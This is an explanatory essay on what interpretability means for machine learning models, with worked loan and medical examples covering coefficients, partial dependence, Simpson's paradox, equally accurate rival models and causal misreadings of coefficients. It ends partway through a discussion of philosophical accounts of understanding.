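# Model interpretability as human understanding of how predictors relate to outcomes

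## What interpretability means and whose understanding counts

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand and state how a machine learning model's inputs relate to its output. It comes up mostly where models affect people's lives, such as when banks use them to assess loan applicants, hospitals to support diagnoses, and courts to inform bail decisions. A model can predict well on past data even if nobody who relies on it can explain why one person got a high score and another a low one. After years of work, researchers still disagree about what it means to understand such a model, partly because they have different people in mind.

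### What a model is

Suppose a lender wants to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, that is, to stop repaying. It has two facts about each applicant: yearly income, and the share of that income that already goes to debt payments. With made-up numbers, a very simple model could look like this:

estimated risk (%) = 20 − 0.2 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 0.5 × debt share (in % of income)

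For someone who earns $50,000 and spends 30% of it on debt, the sum is 20 − 10 + 15, a risk of 25%. Income and debt share are the model's predictors, which many authors call features. The 25% is the model's outcome, which is only an estimate of the actual outcome, whether the applicant later defaults.

The numbers 20, −0.2 and 0.5 are the model's parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. A computer works through records of past loans, for which the lender already knows who defaulted, and adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions fit the records as closely as possible. The parameters then stay fixed. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function f_θ that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x), where θ stands for the parameters. In this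 view, Newton's law of gravitation and a large machine learning model are the same kind of object and differ mainly in size.

The loan equation is a linear model, which multiplies each predictor by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. An extra $10,000 of income takes two percentage points off the risk, whatever the applicant owes. Linear models can also give impossible results, such as a risk of minus 5% for an applicant with an income of $150,000 and a debt share of 10%. Logistic regression avoids this by passing the same kind of weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason for the choice, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016).

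A neural network could use the same two predictors. It feeds them to a layer of small units, each of which computes its own weighted sum and applies a simple curved function to the result. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on until the network produces a prediction. Even a small network of this kind can have hundreds of parameters. An engineer can print out every one of them and still not know how an extra $10,000 changes the risk, because the effect can vary from applicant to applicant and no single parameter specifies it. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings a person cannot follow, whether because it is complex or because it is kept secret. Even the three-term loan equation is opaque to an applicant who never sees it.

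### One definition and three rivals

*Model Interpretability*, an entry in the Statistics.com glossary, defines the term as a person's ability to "understand and articulate" how a model's predictors relate to its outcome.

The glossary's definition of interpretability concerns an ability that some person has or lacks, whereas anyone can compute a model's accuracy by comparing its outcomes with the actual ones, regardless of who will use it. The person must understand the model, not just repeat a sentence about it. Someone who understands the loan equation can work out, for instance, that a $10,000 raise offsets four extra points of debt share. The person must also be able to articulate that understanding in words or symbols that someone else could check. A loan officer who has seen thousands of the model's outcomes may have a reliable sense of which applications will fail but be unable to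 say what it is based on. Finally, the person must understand a relationship between predictors and outcome. Knowing who built the model, which records they used and its error rate is useful, but it doesn't show how income affects the risk.

The glossary entry then distinguishes models by type. It states that people can see the relationships in linear and logistic regression directly in the coefficients, whereas neural networks need additional procedures to provide some understanding. This is a fair rule of thumb, but it leaves out the person who has to understand the model, even though the definition began with that person.

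*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) instead adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. By this definition, a model is interpretable to a refused applicant to the extent that she can understand what caused her refusal. She may need to know very little. Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else they had expected. If a high debt share made the difference between refusal and approval, that fact alone may answer her question, even though it leaves most of the relationship between predictors and outcomes unexplained.

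Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". A model meets this definition if a person given a new application can quickly and correctly say what the model will output. The definition often appears in a looser form from *Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, which replaces the two adverbs with "consistently" and so leaves out speed. Kim and co-authors chose their wording because it can be measured directly. In a pilot study, they timed people sorting new images into groups and counted the correct answers. The method under study summarised a collection of images by typical and untypical examples, so its "results" were groupings, which are quite different from a lender's risk estimates. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for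 a reading group on the paper, pointed out that the pilot study had only three or four subjects.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define the field as the use of machine learning models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships contained in data. For them, interpretation succeeds when an analyst learns something from the model about, for example, borrowers. The model is a tool for understanding something outside it.

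One person can satisfy one of these definitions and fail the rest. The loan officer with a sure feel for the model's decisions meets the standard of Kim and co-authors but fails the glossary's. The refused applicant meets Miller's but may not know what the model would decide for her neighbour. An economist who uses a neural network to find that debt matters much less above a certain income has learned something about borrowers, but may be unable to reproduce any of the network's outcomes. The glossary's definition is demanding because it requires a statement of the relationship, but a person can meet it with a bad model by stating exactly how that model works.

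### Interpretable to whom

Three people deal with the lender's two-predictor equation. The engineer who built it has the coefficients, the training records and the code, and can say how the coefficients might shift if the lender retrained the model on newer loans. The bank's validator, whose job is to check models others built, has the equation and its documentation. The validator can recompute any outcome by hand and may notice that the model gives negative risks to high earners. The applicant has a letter giving the principal reasons the lender refused her. United States rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require the lender to give these reasons, according to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the American standards agency NIST. She learns the direction of one relationship from the reason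 "debt too high in relation to income", but not its size.

Sending the applicant the equation would help only if she reads equations. It might help her more to be told that cutting her debt share from 40% to 30% would lower her estimated risk by five points. The validator could do little with that statement alone, because it describes one change for one applicant. If a neural network replaced the equation, the engineer would still have access to everything but could no longer say how income affects the estimated risk. So what a person can understand of a model depends on the model, what the person is allowed to see, what they already know, and why they need to understand it.

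Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles: those who create a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions with its help, those the decisions concern, those whose data was used to train it, and those who examine it from outside. In their loan scenario, the applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may not want her to know too well, for fear that she will game the system. This worry is realistic, since Lipton notes that people can improve a credit rating by asking for higher credit lines while spending as before, which does not make them any more able to repay. A model can therefore be less interpretable to some people than it could be because someone else prefers it that way.

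A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need, though. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes that conflate a person's job with their expertise. An auditor, for example, may want the same case-by-case detail as the model's creator while knowing far less about machine learning. Similarly, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that model builders, "breakers" who probe models for faults, and consumers of the results in industry negotiate what counts as interpretable at different stages of a project. Broniatowski adds that people in the same role also differ in skills and personality, and that some make better decisions from a short gist than from a detailed account.

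Gambhir and co-authors treat interpretability as mainly a feature of a model's form. They argue that Newton's law is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant has. This is partly right, because almost any reader would find the loan equation easier to understand than the network, and the reason lies in the two models. But Gambhir and co-authors also describe interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe the model, which depends on the user too. The two views are compatible if interpretability belongs to a pairing of model and person, since it can vary with either. "Linear models are interpretable" is then shorthand for the claim that readers with some statistical training can understand linear models with few predictors.

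Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same dependence. Leblanc holds that interpretability is an opinion and that nobody can compute it objectively, since two judges can form quite different ideas of how one model works inside. That seems to go too far. If two validators disagree about what the loan equation does when income rises, at least one of them is wrong, and a few lines of arithmetic will show which. People's understanding varies, but what each person understands is still a fact that others can investigate.

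### Several ideas under one word

After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded in an essay that the term was ill-defined and that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept". Papers had repeatedly called models interpretable, almost always without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a meaning that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined.

The diagnosis rests on two kinds of disagreement. Authors wanted interpretability for different reasons: to trust a model, to find hints of causes in data, to know whether a model would still work in new conditions, to give human decision-makers more information, or to check decisions for fairness. They also meant different things by it. Some meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works, which Lipton divides further into levels, while others meant explanations produced after the fact. Human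 decisions can be interpretable in the second sense without being transparent. People commonly call a loan officer's decisions interpretable because the officer can give reasons for turning someone down, although nobody can trace the brain processes behind those decisions.

Lipton therefore argues that any claim about interpretability must start with a definition, and that anyone who offers explanations after the fact should name a goal and show evidence that the explanations achieve it. Even the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks depends on the definition. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed predictors may be harder for a reader to understand than a compact network. Researchers have not agreed on a definition since then. *GFGE* (2026), an attempt to unify methods for explaining AI, offers working definitions tied to an observer's task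 and background knowledge, and explicitly does not present them as measurement scales.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, propose a way to study interpretability without a settled definition. They treat it as a latent property, which researchers can neither set nor measure directly. Designers can change things that may influence it, such as the number of predictors, whether users see the coefficients, or the layout of the screen. Researchers can then infer it from how well people predict the model's outcomes, whether they follow the model when that would help them, and whether they catch its mistakes. They judge interpretability by what users can do with the model, rather than by how clear its designer finds it.

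This answers Leblanc's worry in practice, since behaviour can be measured even where understanding is private. It does not restore a single concept, however. In the paper's own experiments with apartment prices, the observable abilities did not rise and fall together, which is what one would expect if Lipton is right that "interpretability" covers several things. None of the three abilities requires a person to state the relationship between predictors and outcomes, so measuring them leaves that part of the glossary's definition untested.

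### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

The neighbouring word makes matters worse. Miller equates interpretability with explainability, and Molnar uses the two interchangeably. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call that a misuse. For them interpretability is passive, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, while explainability is active and covers whatever a system does to clarify its workings. Leblanc draws the line in nearly the same place: interpretability is what a person can understand from the model alone, and explaining means supplying information that the model by itself does not show. (Leblanc also uses "predictor" for the whole function, where most authors mean one input.)

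Other authors draw the distinction between interpretability and explainability differently. Gambhir and co-authors use interpretability for reading off how a model computes its output, and explainability for connecting the result with existing scientific knowledge. Broniatowski's NIST report nearly reverses these terms. In it, an explanation describes the steps that led to an output, and an interpretation is what the output means for somebody with a decision to make. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. A validator who knows the coefficients of the loan equation has therefore interpreted the model in Gambhir and co-authors' sense, but explained it in Broniatowski's.

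None of these usages can be shown to be the correct one, so this report chooses one and uses it throughout. Interpretability here means the degree to which a given person can understand and state how a model's predictors relate to its outcome, however the person came by that understanding. The report does not use the term "explainable". A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that is produced after training and does not make the model less complex. It may make an opaque model more interpretable to a particular reader, or only seem to.

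## The relationship between predictors and outcome, in the model and in the world

A person has to understand and state the function f, the rule by which a model turns the values of its predictors into an outcome. A neural network's f is as definite as the lender's linear equation, since the same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can write it in a line. People rarely want the whole of f. A refused applicant may want to know its direction, such as whether a higher income lowers the estimated risk. A validator will also ask about size (how much the risk falls) and shape (whether every extra $10,000 lowers it by the same amount or the effect levels off). Both may need to know about interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. For example, income might matter more for applicants who have paid late before. Any of these answers may hold for some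 applicants and not for others.

### Coefficients, odds and probabilities

In a linear model, one coefficient per predictor settles direction, size and shape at once. Logistic regression also has one coefficient per predictor, but its coefficients are harder to read because the weighted sum is not a probability. It is the log-odds of default. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the risk is 50%, negative when it is lower and positive when it is higher. The S-shaped curve turns them back into a probability:

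probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose the lender's new model uses the number of late payments, L, and yearly income in thousands of dollars, I:

log-odds of default = −1 + 0.5L − 0.02I

An applicant who earns $50,000 and has never paid late has log-odds of −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table.

| Late payments | Estimated risk at $50,000 | Estimated risk at $100,000 |
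|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 5% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 27% |

Two more late payments always add 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the applicant earns. Their effect on the probability depends on the applicant's income and number of earlier late payments. At $50,000, the first two late payments add 15 percentage points and the next two add 23, while at $100,000 the first two add only 7. "Each late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds" is true of every applicant, though it means little to most of them. A statement that each late payment adds a given number of percentage points of risk is true only of some applicants.

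Whether this model contains an interaction therefore depends on the scale. It has none on the log-odds scale, where a late payment has the same effect at every income, but it has one on the probability scale, where a late payment changes a poorer applicant's probability by more percentage points than a richer applicant's. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone describing the relationship has to say which scale they mean.

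A modeller can also add an interaction to the log-odds with a product term, such as −0.004 × L × I. Each late payment then adds 0.5 − 0.004I, which is 0.3 at an income of $50,000 and 0.1 at $100,000. The coefficient 0.5 now describes only applicants with no income, and there may be none. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, deal with this problem by measuring such predictors from a commonly occurring value. If a modeller counts age from 40, for instance, the coefficient of a predictor that interacts with age describes 40-year-olds instead of newborns.

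### Average curves and individual curves

An opaque model has no coefficients of this kind, but anyone who can run it can change a predictor and watch the outcome. Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, does this for a whole set of cases and averages the results. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give the formula, which for one predictor x₁ and N cases amounts to:

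average outcome at v = (1/N) × [f(v, others₁) + f(v, others₂) + … + f(v, others_N)]

Here "others₁" means the first case's own values on the other predictors. To draw the curve for income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to $20,000, leaves everything else as it is, runs the model on every applicant and averages the predicted outcomes. The analyst repeats this at $30,000, $40,000 and so on, and joins the points.

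Averaging can hide a predictor's effect. Take the model f = x₁ × x₂, where x₂ is +1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. At x₁ = 3, half the outcomes are 3 and half are −3, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 at every other value of x₁, so the partial dependence curve is flat. A reader would conclude that x₁ makes no difference, although changing it changes the outcome in every case.

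Goldstein and co-authors produced the same failure with a trained model. They generated 1,000 cases in which one predictor pushed the actual outcome steeply up or down, depending on the sign of another predictor, and trained an ensemble of decision trees on them. The partial dependence curve suggested almost no relationship, which they call "plainly wrong". They propose drawing one curve per case instead of averaging, and call the result an individual conditional expectation plot. For f = x₁ × x₂, the plot shows two groups of lines, one rising and one falling. If a predictor has no interactions, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height, but an average curve cannot show whether they do.

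Another test of the method used Boston housing records and a model that predicts the typical home price in a district. The average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. But the individual curves, shifted to start from the same point, spread apart by as much as about 14% of the range of prices, because age raised the predicted price in some districts and lowered it in others. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that age tended to raise the prediction where homes were large and lower it where they were small.

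Individual curves also have limits. Changing one predictor while holding the rest fixed can create cases that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's predictions for such cases may be arbitrary. Differences between curves also describe the model and may not reflect differences in the world. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) finds that predicted risk jumps between two types of chest pain for some patients but not others, but warns that such variation can come from noise or from overfitting, in which a model reproduces chance patterns in its training data.

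### A relationship that changes sign

Even the direction of a relationship can depend on what else the model includes. The following figures for a flu season are invented.

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old people who fall ill | 20% | 30% |
| Young people who fall ill | 5% | 8% |
| Share of the group that is old | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone who falls ill | 17% | 12.4% |

Vaccinated people do better than unvaccinated people in every age group but worse overall. The overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17% for the vaccinated and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 8% = 12.4% for the unvaccinated. A model whose only predictor is vaccination will therefore give the vaccinated a higher risk. If the modeller adds age as a predictor, the model will give them a lower risk than unvaccinated people of the same age, using the same records.

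Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that each overall rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and the two averages use different weights. A reversal requires the dividing variable, here age, to be related to both falling ill and being vaccinated. If half of each group were old, the overall rates would be 12.5% and 19%, and there would be no reversal. A real example comes from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the share of known cases who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

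Neither direction is an error. Someone forecasting illness who knows only whether a person had the vaccine should use 17% and 12.4%. Someone deciding whether to have the vaccine should compare people of the same age, because the vaccine will not change their age. But dividing people into more groups is not always better. If an analyst compared only people with the same level of antibodies, much of the vaccine's benefit would disappear from the figures, because the vaccine works partly by raising that level. To choose the right comparison, the analyst has to know what affects what, and the illness rates don't contain that information.

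### Equally accurate models that differ

The flu models had different predictors, but models with access to the same predictors can also contain different relationships and still predict equally well. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Breiman's example is a search for the best linear equation with five predictors, which can be chosen from 30 in about 140,000 ways. Many of the resulting equations will usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three such equations as an illustration, and only one predictor appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. Breiman also trained the same small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same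 test error.

For example, suppose the lender counts late card payments, C, and late loan payments, L, and every past borrower had the same number of each. Then 0.5L, 0.5C and 1.5C − L give identical results for all of them, so the lender can't use past records to choose between the three models. Yet in the last one, a late loan payment *lowers* the estimated risk. The models give different results only when an applicant's two counts differ. For an applicant with two late loan payments and no late card payments, they add 1, 0 and −2 to the log-odds.

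It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, had software train up to about 20 models on each of 35 datasets and kept those whose error was within 5% of the best. They averaged the partial dependence curves of these models, drew an uncertainty band around the average, and measured coverage, the share of the best model's own curve that lay inside the band. Coverage was below 70% on 15 of the 29 datasets with a result, so the best model's curve is often untypical. But coverage is a poor measure of how much the models disagree, because a band around an average tends to narrow as more models are averaged. With only two models, the band can reach from one curve to the other, and coverage was at least 96% on the five datasets listed with exactly two. Coverage was also lower where a larger share of models did well. Cavus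 and colleagues attribute this to more varied explanations, but some of the pattern may come from how they built the band.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the effect to noise. If borrowers with identical records often differ in whether they repay, no model can predict very well, and many will do about equally well. Rudin expects fewer equally good models in image recognition, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists methods that compute or approximate the full set of near-best models, rather than a handful of examples, for decision trees, risk scores and several other types. An analyst can then report how important a predictor is across the whole set.

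A validator who checks a lender's decisions can mostly ignore the rival models, since the lender used only one model to refuse applicants. An economist who wants to learn about borrowers has to consider the rivals too, because a relationship found in one good model may be absent from another that is just as accurate.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Three relationships between predictors and outcome are easy to confuse: the one in the model, the one in the data and the causal one in the world. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example of the difference, from a large project in the mid-1990s on patients with pneumonia. Researchers trained models to estimate each patient's probability of dying. Hospitals could then admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer.

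Neural networks gave the most accurate estimates. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a measure of how often a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The researchers also tried a system that produces readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The rule made no medical sense, but it accurately described the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

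The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it there. They knew ways to fix it, such as leaving asthma out of the predictors, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project used logistic regression instead, even though it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative coefficient, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

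Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model on the records of 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each predictor, and theirs also included curves for some pairs of predictors. Asthma again lowered the estimated risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that patients with these conditions received earlier or more care, but say that someone would have to investigate before changing the model.

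Asthma lowered the estimated risk in the model, and asthmatic patients did die less often in the data, but asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous for a patient who doesn't get intensive care. The model was right about who dies under the usual care, which its training data could show. The hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. The researchers used medical knowledge to change the coefficient, deliberately, so that the model no longer matched its data. Someone who knew nothing about asthma could have read the same rule and understood the model just as well without noticing anything wrong.

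The rule system, the logistic regression and the additive model all agreed about asthma because they learned from patients whom the hospitals had treated in the same way. This weakens a popular argument for trusting an effect when models agree on it. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026), for example, proposes to compare partial dependence curves across all near-best models, and treats agreement among them as strong evidence that an effect is a stable feature of the phenomenon. Such agreement does rule out a quirk of one model, which is useful given the Rashomon effect, but the models can still share a pattern that comes from how the patients were treated.

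### Reading a coefficient as an effect

People tend to interpret readable models causally, as Caruana and co-authors acknowledge. In their model, the risk of dying from pneumonia jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump could reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. Either jump could also come from overfitting, from predictors related to age, or from something nobody measured. Adding or removing a predictor and retraining the model would have changed some of the curves for other predictors.

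Epidemiologists call one common version of this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table in a medical paper typically lists an adjusted estimate for each predictor in a regression. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a page from a tool for drawing causal diagrams, describes the simplest case. A researcher wants to estimate the effect of X on Y and includes Z in the regression because Z influences both. If the assumptions hold, the coefficient of X estimates the effect of X. The fallacy is to believe that the coefficient of Z therefore estimates the effect of Z.

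Westreich and Greenland show what goes wrong in a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of infection, and that all three affect stroke. The regression is:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Under these assumptions, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke at any given age and level of smoking. But β₂ is only part of the effect of smoking. Smoking also raises the risk of stroke by making HIV infection more likely, and β₂ excludes that part because the regression holds HIV status fixed. Likewise, β₃ excludes any effect of age through smoking and HIV.

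The lender's logistic model has the same problem. Suppose an extra $10,000 of income leads people to make 0.4 fewer late payments. The income coefficient lowers the log-odds by 0.2, and the avoided late payments lower them by roughly another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A person who read the coefficient of −0.02 per $1,000 as the effect of a raise would see only about half of that effect. They would still be reading the model correctly, because its log-odds do fall by only 0.2 when income rises by $10,000 and late payments are held fixed.

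Unmeasured factors make the coefficients harder to interpret. Suppose that chronic stress makes people both smoke and have strokes, and that nobody recorded it. According to Westreich and Greenland, such a factor does not bias the HIV coefficient, because it is linked to HIV only through smoking, which is in the regression. But the smoking coefficient includes some of the effect of stress, and the age coefficient is biased too. If older people smoke more regardless of stress, a young heavy smoker is more likely to be under stress than an old one. Comparing people who smoke the same amount therefore creates a link between age and stress that wasn't there before. Product terms are biased in the same way, so an interaction in the model need not mean that changing one factor would alter the effect of another.

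### From a faithful account to a claim about the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that these errors are not due to poor data or careless reading, so a better model and a better explanation would not fix them. They criticize a common scientific practice in which researchers train an opaque model, apply a post-hoc explanation method such as SHAP, and present the result as a finding about nature. SHAP gives each predictor a number for its contribution to one output. The practice relies on checking that the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does. Neither check examines how the phenomenon itself works, so passing both, even perfectly, cannot establish a claim about the phenomenon.

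Oh and Jin support this with three cases. In one, an actual study by DeGrave and co-authors, networks learned to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays and did well on test images from the same sources. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output much more than swapping other patches of the same size, so the explanations were faithful. But the markers were useful only because the positive and negative images came from different places. In this case, more testing exposed the problem, as the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

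Suppose instead that sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can reach. A model that detects disease and a model that detects posture would then make the same predictions for every available patient. No test on those patients could tell the models apart, just as no past record could separate the lender's three formulas for late payments. A sick patient lying as healthy patients do would distinguish them, but researchers would have to produce such a case deliberately, perhaps by altering an image, or find a ward that positions everyone alike. Either way, they would need knowledge about disease and posture that they didn't get from the models.

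In the last case, two models agree with the phenomenon on all possible inputs, but only one works the way the phenomenon does. Similarly, two programs can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, one by adding them up and the other by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both models are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who has the matching model will believe something true about nature, but only by luck, because she would have had the same grounds for a false belief if she had been given the other model.

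Oh and Jin accept that building causal knowledge into the model can limit it to representing relationships of the right kind. They point out that the modeller supplies this knowledge before training, and that the model may still carry out each permitted step in a way that nature does not.

Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified if it comes from a dependable process, so they object that a good record of prediction is enough for some kinds of knowledge. Oh and Jin attribute this position to Juan Durán and accept it for predictions: a doctor can be justified in trusting a reliable diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. They reject it only for claims about how the phenomenon works. That division seems right, but it leaves out the questions that hospitals and lenders most often ask, which are about what would happen if they acted differently. Oh and Jin count such "what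 if" relationships as part of a phenomenon's structure. Yet if a model's predictions stayed correct even when doctors deliberately changed the treatment, doctors could use them to answer their question, however the model worked inside. Oh and Jin's perfect model shows that tracking can't reveal a mechanism, but not that it can't support advice about what to do once somebody has tested the model under changed treatment. Nobody had tested the pneumonia models this way, since their data came from the usual care.

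Sullivan (2022) takes a more hopeful view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, arguing that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, limits what we can learn about the world from the model more than opacity does. Sullivan's first example is a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a grid and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up in separate clusters, which explained how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences alone. Knowing every move of every coin still would not have shown why any actual city is segregated. Surveys and studies of where people choose to live could help show this, and years later such research gave Schelling's explanation limited support.

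Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies images of skin lesions as cancerous or not. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to that understanding. The second, Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that its predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only on signs of disease. Researchers could draw hypotheses from the network but would have to test them. The third predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, and its makers took the result as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Its predictions relied on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures,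 which have nothing to do with hormones, so it offers no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why the three networks differ in how much understanding they provide, since they are equally opaque.

The comparison shows that a person can learn about the world from a model without following its inner steps, though they may still need to know something about what the model relies on. The objection to the photograph study depends on knowing that the network used grooming, and Sullivan allows for rough methods that highlight which parts of an image mattered. Sullivan's position also conflicts less with Oh and Jin's than it first seems to. Sullivan holds that a detailed account of the model is unnecessary for understanding the phenomenon, and Oh and Jin hold that it is insufficient, but on both views scientists need evidence from outside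 the model.

They leave open what the model contributes once that evidence is available. For Sullivan, the model itself explains the phenomenon. Beisbart (2025) disagrees in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, arguing that to understand why something happened, a person must have an explanation, accept it with good reason and be able to reason with it. A network that forecasts a thunderstorm provides such understanding only if it contains an explanation of the storm, and scientists typically do not know whether it does. Beisbart allows that networks can supply useful information to a larger investigation. This more modest description fits the pneumonia case better than Sullivan's does. The asthma rule did not explain why asthmatic patients survived, but it gave the researchers a reason to investigate, and they found the explanation in how hospitals had treated those patients.

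## What it takes to understand a model and to say what one has understood

The researchers who found the asthma rule could repeat it accurately, and so could anyone they showed it to. A person can repeat a true sentence about a model without understanding the model, however, and philosophers disagree about what else it takes. They developed their accounts mostly for scientific theories. The lender's logistic model is a convenient place to try them out, because nothing in it is hidden:

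log-odds of default = −1 + 0.5L − 0.02I

As before, L is the number of late payments and I is yearly income in thousands of dollars.

### Knowing why and understanding why

An applicant who earns $50,000 and has paid late four times gets log-odds of −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, which is a risk of 50%, and the lender refuses her. If she grasps that the model puts her risk at 50%, she understands *that* something is so. The lender's letter gives late payments as the main reason, so she also knows why the lender refused her. Many philosophers would still say that she may not understand why it did.

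*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) illustrates the gap with a child who hears that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the house burned but can't explain how wiring starts a fire. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) describes an adult in the same position, who has heard many times that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. He has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano the size of Krakatoa erupted. The refused applicant may be no better off, because her letter doesn't tell her what would have happened if she had paid late only twice.

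The gap has no sharp boundary, because understanding comes in degrees and knowing usually does not. Explaining that "the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round" counts as understanding in a primary school but not in an astrophysics seminar. Wei's formal logic represents these degrees as levels, which start at a minimum roughly equal to knowing why and approach ideal understanding as a limit. The logic can express that the validator understands a refusal better than the applicant does. Wei deliberately leaves open what makes one level higher than another, and the main philosophical accounts disagree about this.

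### What someone who understands can do

One account of understanding is based on the ability to answer what-if questions. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski developed it from James Woodward's work on explanation. According to *Axe the X in XAI*, a later chapter by Páez, they hold that people understand something if they can tell what would have happened had things been different, what would happen if something changed, and how to bring about a change they want.

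With the loan equation, the refused applicant could answer all of these. With two late payments instead of four, her log-odds would have been −1 and her risk 27%. If the lender approves people below 30%, she would also be approved with four late payments if she earned $100,000, since −1 + 2 − 2 is again −1. These answers describe only the model, so she couldn't infer from them what a raise would do for her in real life.

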